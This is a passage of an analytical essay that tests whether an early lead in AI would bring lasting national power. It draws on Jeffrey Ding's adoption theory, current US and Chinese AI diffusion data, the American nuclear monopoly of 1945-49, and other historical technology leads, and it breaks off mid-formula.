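Ding opposes the view that power goes to the country that first dominates a few fast-growing new industries, known as leading sectors. In this view, a near-monopoly in those industries brings profits and exports, which can pay for military strength until rivals learn to compete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's book, compares the leading-sector view to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon. Bessent's "game over" remark fits the leading-sector view.

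Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and make other inventions more valuable. Even a very successful new industry is a small part of the economy. If an industry that accounts for 3 percent of output doubles its productivity, the country produces about 3 percent more. A technology that raises productivity by 10 percent in industries making up 80 percent of output increases national output by 8 percent.

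Those gains arrive slowly because users have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big improvement came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Thousands of ordinary companies need people who can make such changes, so Ding gives most weight to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce many competent engineers, and less to a country's most brilliant inventors.

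### Britain, America and Japan

Ding attributes Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution to the spread of machinery through many industries. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes taught workers at night. But Britain also dominated textiles, the leading sector of the time, so this case fits both theories.

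Germany and the United States make a better test. In the late 19th century, Germany had the most admired chemical industry and many of the best scientists, yet the United States became the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers in many industries adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts. They also scaled up basic chemical processes that Germans had done much to develop.

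Japan is the most useful case because the leading-sector view predicted that it would overtake the United States, and it didn't. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, especially in services. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in the following decade. Ding also compared a larger group of countries and found more computerization where software training was stronger.

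*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects a set of reviews and a reply from Ding. The reviewers mostly accept that scholars have paid too little attention to technology adoption, but they disagree with Ding about how much adoption explains.

David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had too few people. He puts its population at about a third of America's, but Ding's figure of about half is closer. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan reached 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total American output. Those two figures can't use the same prices, because a country with half the people and 85 percent of the output per person would have only about 43 percent of the total output. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the strong yen, so Kang's point is better than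 Ding's reply suggests.

Kang also blames political reluctance to reform for Japan's growth of less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Slow computerization could also have resulted from that reluctance. Even so, Japan's experience shows that dominating a leading sector isn't enough to overtake a larger rival.

China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that large populations are expensive to look after and that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He puts China's economy at around 65 percent of America's, which makes its output per person about 16 percent of America's. The political scientist Michael Beckley measures power by multiplying total output by output per person, which gives China about a tenth of America's score. That seems too low, given that China's control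 of critical materials helped persuade Washington to resume chip sales.

Daniel Drezner objects on more practical grounds that people can recognize a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that no politician plans for a change that takes decades. Ding points to researchers who try to identify such technologies early by counting how many different kinds of patents mention them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note that Ding doesn't specify in advance which training systems will work, and that governments sometimes block useful technologies for political reasons. They also suggest that countries with an early monopoly on a technology may be more likely to adopt it widely, which would make the two theories hard to separate.

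### How long adoption has taken

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from how its use grew afterward. Use climbs steeply at first and then levels off, so the bend in the curve indicates when a country started.

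Adoption lags vary widely. In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn reported a standard deviation of 39 years around an average then estimated at 47 years. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18 percent. Newer technologies also spread faster, a trend that began long before computers.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

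These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it takes to spread through the economy. Americans and Chinese were both using large language models soon after their invention, so evidence on how intensively countries use a technology is more relevant to them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner, but that during the 20th century they fell further behind rich ones in how intensively they used them. This supports Ding's emphasis on widespread use, although a comparison of rich and poor countries is weak evidence about a contest between two great powers.

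Suppose the United States gets a new technology six months before China and takes 15 years to build it into its economy. If China takes 14 years, it finishes six months before the United States. A modest difference in adoption speed can therefore outweigh the American lead.

### From a better model to a changed workplace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in a 2025 essay and in the newsletter they renamed after it, AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as other powerful technologies have, and they compare it to electricity. They divide the process into four steps:

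1. Researchers develop a new capability.
2. Companies build products that use it.
3. People learn to use the products.
4. Organizations, laws and habits change to take advantage of them.

A better model directly speeds up only the early steps. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite its obvious drawbacks, because the obstacles to replacing it are institutional. A faster tool also sometimes fails to produce more of what people want. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many documents, the case may take just as long.

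Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year after it released reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning model automatically. That rise counts slightly against their argument, because a product change removed a barrier they might have expected to last.

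Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most earlier technologies, which is true if adoption means trying it. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* cite estimates that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If AI made those hours a third more productive, productivity across the economy would rise by 0.2 to 1.2 percent. This helps explain why Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but calls the evidence for the whole economy "early and mixed".

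### Spending in America, AI Plus in China

According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the two governments are acting on different views of where power comes from. America is concentrating on the most advanced models and chips, and China on putting AI to use.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion in three years. On average, each of the four American companies would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

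China's "AI Plus" plan aims to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines set targets for new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It is unclear what would count as meeting these targets. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asks who decides whether a technology has spread successfully, and by which measure. Phones with AI assistants that their owners never use could count toward the 70 percent target without raising productivity.

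Chinese companies also release many of their models as open weights, and Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. These downloads make China's technology more influential abroad, but foreigners get much of the economic benefit. The American company Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, a cheap Chinese model, for its customer service agent.

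Surveys of use give a mixed picture:

- *Individuals.* Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use of generative AI in the United States at 62 percent in May 2026. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. The Chinese count is eleven months older, so the gap today may be smaller.
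- *Firms.* *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Most of the adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.
- *Industry.* The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and 34,000 in the United States. Many of them use little AI, but factories that already have robots and engineers to run them should find it easier to add more. Chan also reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots last year, though he notes that American companies lead in self-driving cars.
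- *Government.* American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024. In early 2025, one district of Shenzhen announced 70 "AI employees" built on DeepSeek's models. Both figures tell us what officials have switched on, and very little about how much work it does.

Overall, the United States seems to be ahead in office work and software, while China is better placed in manufacturing. Ding expects America to do better. In his book he cites its stronger software engineering and businesses' wider use of computing, and he told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. His theory therefore undermines Bessent's reasoning more than Bessent's conclusion. Ding complains that Washington worries too much about keeping inventions from China, and he warns that turning away Chinese students would shrink America's supply of AI engineers.

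### If AI can do the work of adopting itself

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, might drive its own adoption. A shortage of engineers who can connect new technology to a company's old systems often slows adoption, and AI agents can already do some of that work. In Ding's theory, a country needs many years to train a broad base of engineers, but a company could rent AI engineers by the hour. The supply of engineers would then depend largely on compute, so adoption would start to favor the United States.

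AI that could do a whole job might also require less reorganization than electricity did. A company could give it the same files and deadlines as a new employee. New companies could build themselves around AI and take customers from those that adopt it more slowly.

A model able to replace researchers would be even less like electricity, because it could have large effects before most of the economy had adopted it. If AI did the research at a single frontier company, that company could speed up without any change in hospitals or factories. Mythos Preview has already affected software security in this way, through a small group of partners. Ding's cases are about productivity across whole economies and give little guidance on advantages that come before wide adoption. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that a gradual start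 doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving itself. A model might design a drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years. Investors at Citadel Securities also distinguish improvement from adoption, in an essay quoted by Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, if engineering accounts for half of a ten-year adoption, the process will take at least five years however fast AI does the engineering. Halving the time would still be a big change, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

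Adoption has been very fast inside AI companies such as OpenAI, whose researchers already rely heavily on agents. These users are unusually skilled and face few outside rules, so they show how quickly people can adopt AI when the usual obstacles are missing.

AI adoption looks much more ordinary in most businesses. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent use AI, about three times the share for all firms. If AI had removed the need for in-house expertise, small firms should be closer behind. OpenAI has also been sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that deploying the models still takes expertise.

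The firms in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* expected adoption to rise from 18 to 22 percent in six months. Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped curve:

share of firms = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, a sets the starting point and b sets the speed. On this curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows at a constant rate, about 28 percent every six months. If all firms eventually adopt AI, half will be using it by about the start of 2029 and 80 percent by late 2031, though using it well will take longer.

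That survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos, so its results are little evidence of what the newest agents can do for a business. If adoption follows the curve, about 27 percent of firms will be using AI by the end of 2026. A much higher figure, especially among small firms, would suggest that AI has begun to speed up its own adoption.

Faster adoption would strengthen Bessent's claim. A six-month lead is about 3 percent of a 15-year adoption period but a quarter of a two-year one. The lead would matter most if American models could do the work of adoption and Chinese models could not. Once a cheap open-weight model could do that work, Chinese companies could start adopting AI the same way without waiting to match the best American model.

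## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

A government could use the atomic bomb as soon as it had a few bombs and the aircraft to drop them, without waiting for the technology to spread through the economy. From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had any. That lead was more than four times as long as the longest estimate of China's lag in AI. Nobody disputes that the bomb was a jump in capability or that one country alone had it, so the case tests the later steps of Bessent's argument: whether a lead lasts, whether it brings power, and whether rivals can undo that power. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly look to the atomic age, including the monopoly, for lessons about superintelligence.

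### A jump in power but not in price

In 1940, no explosive was even twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). The increase from 1940 to 1945 is the 7,000-year jump mentioned earlier.

The atomic bomb barely changed explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, in 2014 prices, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. The bomb figure covers a finished weapon and the TNT figure only the explosive, so the real difference was probably small. Including the cost of the factories, the first nine bombs cost about $111,000 per ton. The United States had a far more powerful weapon than any other country,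 but it couldn't make many quickly.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. The United States found out by filtering radioactive dust from the air over the North Pacific. In 1946, CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). They repeated that date five days before the test.

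Other predictions of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb ranged from two years to never, the historian Michael Gordin said in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010). General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, settled on 20 years. Groves had cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but couldn't say so publicly because it was classified. Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues tended to say five years.

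The CIA also relied too heavily on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. In January 1947, a source reported that a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use in such quantities except to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was enough of it to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. This was good evidence that the Soviet Union had got past the uranium bottleneck, but the analysts discounted it because it did not fit prewar estimates of Soviet reserves.

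Stalin made the bomb his top priority on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The crash program took four years, slightly longer than the three and a half that Gordin gives for the American one. Outside help therefore did not make the Soviet project faster than the original. It allowed a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and did not yet know where to find enough uranium, to work at nearly the same speed. The help and the existing Soviet expertise were of several kinds:

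- *Espionage.* Soviet agents obtained about a thousand useful pages. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, separately revealed that plutonium would not work in the simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. It detonates too early, so the bomb has to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Fuchs also described the American plutonium bomb in some detail, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. Historians identified a fourth spy in the project, Oscar Seborer, only recently, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).
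- *Published facts.* Six days after Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project. It left out anything that a well-equipped laboratory would need more than a year or two to work out. The Soviets translated it and distributed it far more widely than the stolen documents.
- *German uranium and scientists.* A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, said this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. About 200 German specialists also went to work in the Soviet Union, where one of them, Nikolaus Riehl, played a key role in producing uranium metal.
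- *Soviet science.* By 1941, two Soviet physicists, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material. Physicists of that quality could check stolen information and fill the gaps in it.

David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet project, believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Gordin thinks they would not have needed much longer without the secrets. The Soviets were also slow to use some of the information. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the German army was approaching the city. Nobody acted on the report for about a year.

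The time saved by each kind of help can't simply be added up, because a stolen design is useless until there is plutonium to put in it. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck, and problems closed the first plutonium reactor for a year. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway said that by 1951 the Soviet program involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium in East Germany. That ore may well have mattered as much as the information Fuchs supplied.

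### Why the monopoly brought less than expected

The United States had very few bombs for most of the monopoly. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives an older, higher series.

| Year | Bombs, official figure | Bombs, older series | Total explosive power, official (megatons) |
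|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

Military planners estimated that they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). When President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray". The United States did not have 400 bombs until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

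The bombs were also not ready to drop, because the armed forces stored them in pieces and had no teams after the war to assemble them. Assembling one took 39 people more than two days. Through 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs, and all of them were stationed at one base in New Mexico.

A few bombs could not have won a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that about 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs would have done the same damage as the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. By that measure, the 13 bombs of 1947 equaled about 27,000 tons of ordinary bombs, or 1 percent of what the Allies had dropped on Europe. In May 1949, a military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its army's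 ability to advance into Western Europe.

Holloway says that Soviet policy was to build a bomb as quickly as possible and, until then, to deny Washington any diplomatic benefit from its monopoly by refusing to be intimidated. Stalin said publicly in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He expected another great war in 20 or 30 years, but did not believe that the Americans, who were sending their soldiers home, were about to start one.

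US Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped to use the bomb to apply political pressure, but it did little to loosen Stalin's hold on Eastern Europe, where Soviet troops were already in place. By early 1949, communists controlled Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.

In June 1948, Stalin cut the land routes to West Berlin, though the Soviet Union did not yet have an atomic bomb. The United States sent 60 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. American and British aircraft supplied the city with food and coal until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

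### The case that the monopoly worked

Winston Churchill said in 1949 that the American bomb was all that had kept Europe from falling to communism. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the monopoly gave the Western powers the confidence to create a West German state over Stalin's objections. The Berlin crisis fits this view, because Stalin never ordered his forces to shoot down the supply planes. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway concludes that the American bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because it feared looking weak.

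The Korean War is further evidence that the American monopoly restrained Stalin. Gordin says that after the Soviet test, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin whether he could now reunify Korea, and Stalin agreed. If losing the monopoly made the United States less able to deter that attack, the monopoly must have restrained him before.

But the military balance had hardly changed. The Soviet Union had just exploded its only bomb, and the United States had about 170. American troops had left South Korea, and the communists had won the civil war in China, so Stalin had other reasons to think an attack would succeed. Gordin says the evidence remains unclear without North Korea's archives.

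The monopoly probably helped discourage a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but there is much less evidence that it made Stalin give up anything he already held. Bessent's "game over" would require the power to make a rival give up what it already holds.

### Proposals for preventive war

Some people in the West wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In a 1946 memorandum, Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic program of any country that was not a firm ally. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

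Truman never adopted a policy of preventive attack. The United States had too few bombs to be sure of destroying the Soviet nuclear program, and didn't know where all of it was. According to Gordin, it had no human spies inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also have responded by occupying Western Europe. In April 1950, NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected a preventive attack because it would probably not force Moscow to surrender and because many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

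Some of the most prominent public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. Days later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for saying he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

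The intelligence failure made it harder to plan any use of the monopoly. A government that expects its lead to last until 1953 has little reason to hurry in 1948. American leaders learned the actual end date only after the monopoly was over.

### The Baruch Plan

Washington also tried to use its position to negotiate. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect member countries, and no country could veto punishment for violations. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

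The Soviet Union instead wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls afterward, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Baruch's plan would have required it to open its mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. The United States, for its part, would have had to give up its bombs under the Soviet plan before it could check whether anyone else was building them. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

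Earlier talks between Washington and Moscow might have created more trust, but Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman told him. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the two governments had no substantive discussions about the bomb in the ten months between Hiroshima and Baruch's speech. The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted to go further than talks and treat the weapon as a common danger from the start. Holloway once agreed with Bohr but came to doubt that Stalin would have seen it that way.

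The nuclear monopoly is a poor precedent for Bessent's claim that China agreed to AI talks because America was ahead. America's lead was much larger in 1946, and it was one of the main obstacles to a nuclear deal. But China and the United States are discussing incident reports and testing methods, which require far less of either side than giving up a weapon.

### The next jump

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, which can release far more energy. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew of the idea in the 1940s, but Soviet leaders gave it a lower priority until Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that the United States would develop one. Beria had received a proposal the previous summer but had not acted on it. Within days of the announcement he asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them in February.

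| Date | Country | Device | Explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Two-stage, weighing more than 60 tons | 10 |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake", light enough for an aircraft | 0.4 |
| March 1954 | United States | Two-stage, light enough to adapt for an aircraft | 15 |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 |

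How far the Soviets lagged in thermonuclear weapons depends on which of their tests counts. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that CIA historians called the 1953 device the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon and stressed that it came only nine months after the American one. It also had an advantage over the American device of 1952, which no aircraft could have carried.

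The later date is the better measure of when the Soviet Union caught up. The layer cake alternated fission material with fusion fuel, and designers could increase its power only so far. A two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel, could be made almost arbitrarily powerful. The Soviet layer cake was also no more powerful than an older type of weapon, the half-megaton pure fission bomb that the United States had tested in November 1952. Measured by the later date, the Soviet Union was three years behind, about a year less than with the first atomic bomb.

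Espionage seems to have helped the Soviets less with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs passed on an early American design in 1948, and Moscow set up two research groups, only one of which saw it. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with the layer cake design. The stolen design turned out to be a dead end in both countries. Before testing their two-stage bomb in 1955, Soviet scientists told their leaders they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought it likely from the size of American explosions. Holloway takes this as a sign that the Soviet scientists had found the design themselves.

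Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

He is right about invention, but the American lead in production lasted much longer. Holloway estimates that the Soviet stockpile was probably about a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s. The total power of American weapons rose from 73 megatons in 1953 to over 17,500 in 1957. A later study at the main Russian weapons laboratory reportedly concluded that the 1953 arsenal could not have won a war, but that the 1957 one could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. The United States was therefore most dangerous to the Soviet Union several years after losing its monopoly, when the Soviets could have retaliated.

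### Where the comparison with AI holds

The American nuclear monopoly supports Bessent's emphasis on compute more than his emphasis on a jump in capability. Having the only bomb mattered less than having many bombs and enough bombers, just as having the best model matters less if a country lacks the chips to run it widely. The United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China, which is close to its advantage over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

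Export controls on chips resemble the attempt to corner the uranium supply, but they have a better chance of lasting. The Soviet Union found uranium in territory it controlled once it began searching seriously, but China can't get lithography machines that way. Analysts can also count Chinese chips and data centers much more reliably than the CIA could count Soviet uranium. Even so, the calcium shipments are a reason to examine claims such as Meituan's about training on Chinese chips before dismissing them as impossible.

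Secrecy is much weaker in AI than it was for the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists had spies and a published history of the American bomb project, but they couldn't buy an American bomb and experiment with it. Chinese developers can distill any American model that is on sale, which may be one reason they are months behind rather than years.

An old bomb also keeps its value better than an old AI model. A copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, and the Soviet Union did not need as many bombs as the United States to inflict severe damage in response to an attack. A Chinese model that matches Mythos Preview in 2027 will face software that defenders have had months to repair, as well as more advanced American models. Matching an old American model may therefore protect China less than matching an old American bomb protected the Soviet Union.

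Grace points out that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons sometimes mean a different jump, in which a pile of uranium goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The chain reaction dies out if each split atom causes slightly less than one more to split, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. The research feedback loop has a similar threshold at r = 1. The four years of monopoly are not evidence of whether AI will cross it.

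## Why some technology leads lasted and others did not

Whether four years is a long or a short time to hold a major technology alone depends on how long other leads have lasted. Rivals matched the first two technologies in this table quickly, but have taken much longer over the other three:

| Technology | Leader | Lead began | Rival's first version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship with only heavy main guns | Britain | December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
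| Long-range missile | Soviet Union | August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Stealth combat aircraft | United States | 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |
| Fighter engine for sustained supersonic flight without afterburners | United States | 2005 | China, none confirmed in service | 21 years so far |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands | 2019 | None in production | 7 years so far |

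These lags depend on which start and end points are used. China's J-20 came 34 years after the first American stealth aircraft but only 12 years after the F-22, the fighter it most resembles. A rival's first version may also be much worse than the original, so matching the original's capability often takes longer.

### The Dreadnought

The Royal Navy's HMS Dreadnought had ten heavy guns when it was commissioned, while earlier battleships usually had four. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) estimates that the ship had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Britain had the most of these older ships, so it lost the most when they became obsolete.

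In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the size of the jump to the dreadnought battleship helped Germany gain on Britain, according to Albert Chavez's review of the book. Germany started behind, but it had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon. Britain couldn't have avoided this by holding the design back. Robert Farley notes in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that Japan and the United States had the idea first but built their ships more slowly.

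Germany caught up even though its own navy slowed the work. Admiral Tirpitz feared that more capable ships would cost too much to keep their political support. German yards went on developing obsolete designs until late 1905, although they had known of the new concept since 1903. Tirpitz also obstructed German research on turbines, the engines that made Dreadnought so fast. Germany's first equivalent, the Nassau, had smaller guns and old-fashioned piston engines.

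German industry soon caught up. By 1911, German companies without foreign partners were building modern turbines. Six inches of Krupp's armor already protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British Harvey steel. Gilli and Gilli estimate that catching up took three to five years. By their figures, 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

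But Germany never caught up in numbers. Britain entered the First World War with 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. The jump had made Britain's old ships much less valuable, but its shipyards could still build more new ones than any other country's.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, in August 1957, and used the same rocket that October to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. Its Atlas missile first flew its full range in November 1958.

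The Soviet R-7 missile was a poor weapon, though many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. It took hours to prepare, could not stay fueled for long because its liquid oxygen boiled away, and needed a huge, exposed launch site. Soviet leaders built only a handful of these sites and waited for better missiles. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

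By the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States was ahead, with well over 100 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's few dozen. It was also about to deploy Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that could wait in an underground silo for years and launch within minutes.

The American lead in numbers didn't last either. The United States stopped at 1,054 long-range missiles in 1967, and the Soviet Union passed that total around the end of the decade.

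### Stealth, engines and lithography

A stealth aircraft reflects very little radar energy back to the enemy. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published some of the essential mathematics in Moscow in 1962, and engineers at the American company Lockheed used it in the 1970s to design the F-117. But the equations were only a small part of the work. The aircraft's shape made it so unstable that it "could not even taxi straight" without flight-control software. Three screw heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch could make it visible to radar.

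China had extensive access to American technology while developing its own stealth fighter, the J-20. It obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and hackers later took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for American stealth fighters. The J-20 still did not enter service until 2017, about twenty years after the project began. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22, with a less stealthy shape and weaker engines.

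Jet engines have been even harder to match. Some of their parts operate in gas hotter than the metal's melting point, so manufacturers cast turbine blades as single crystals and cool them through tiny holes. An error of a tenth of a millimeter in the gap around a rotating part can affect the whole engine. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* notes that only a handful of countries can make military jet engines.

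China has worked on fighter engines of this type since the 1980s and spent about $22 billion on them between 2010 and 2015. Newdick (2026) reports in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that the J-20s that rehearsed for an air show on December 4 still used engines from the older WS-10 family. It is unclear how many aircraft have the more powerful WS-15, which is meant to allow sustained supersonic flight without afterburners. Li (2026) reports in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* that a commentator on Chinese state television said the domestic engines already in service can do this, but the commentator gave no test results.

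China's C919 airliner also still uses engines from a Franco-American company. A Chinese replacement may be certified in 2027 or 2028 (于, 2026, *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*). To be certified, the engine must pass tests for ice, water and bird strikes, and regulators must then approve the airliner again with the new engine. More money can't shorten these tests much.

ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are also very hard to build. Each one fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light. Air and ordinary lenses absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML needed about two decades to get from research to mass production. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, had once led the lithography business but never brought such a machine to market. By late 2025, a Chinese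 team that included former ASML engineers had reportedly built a prototype that generated the light but had not made working chips.

### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying the best weapons has become much harder since 1900 because the weapons have become so much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts might interfere with each other, and *n* parts form

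n × (n − 1) / 2

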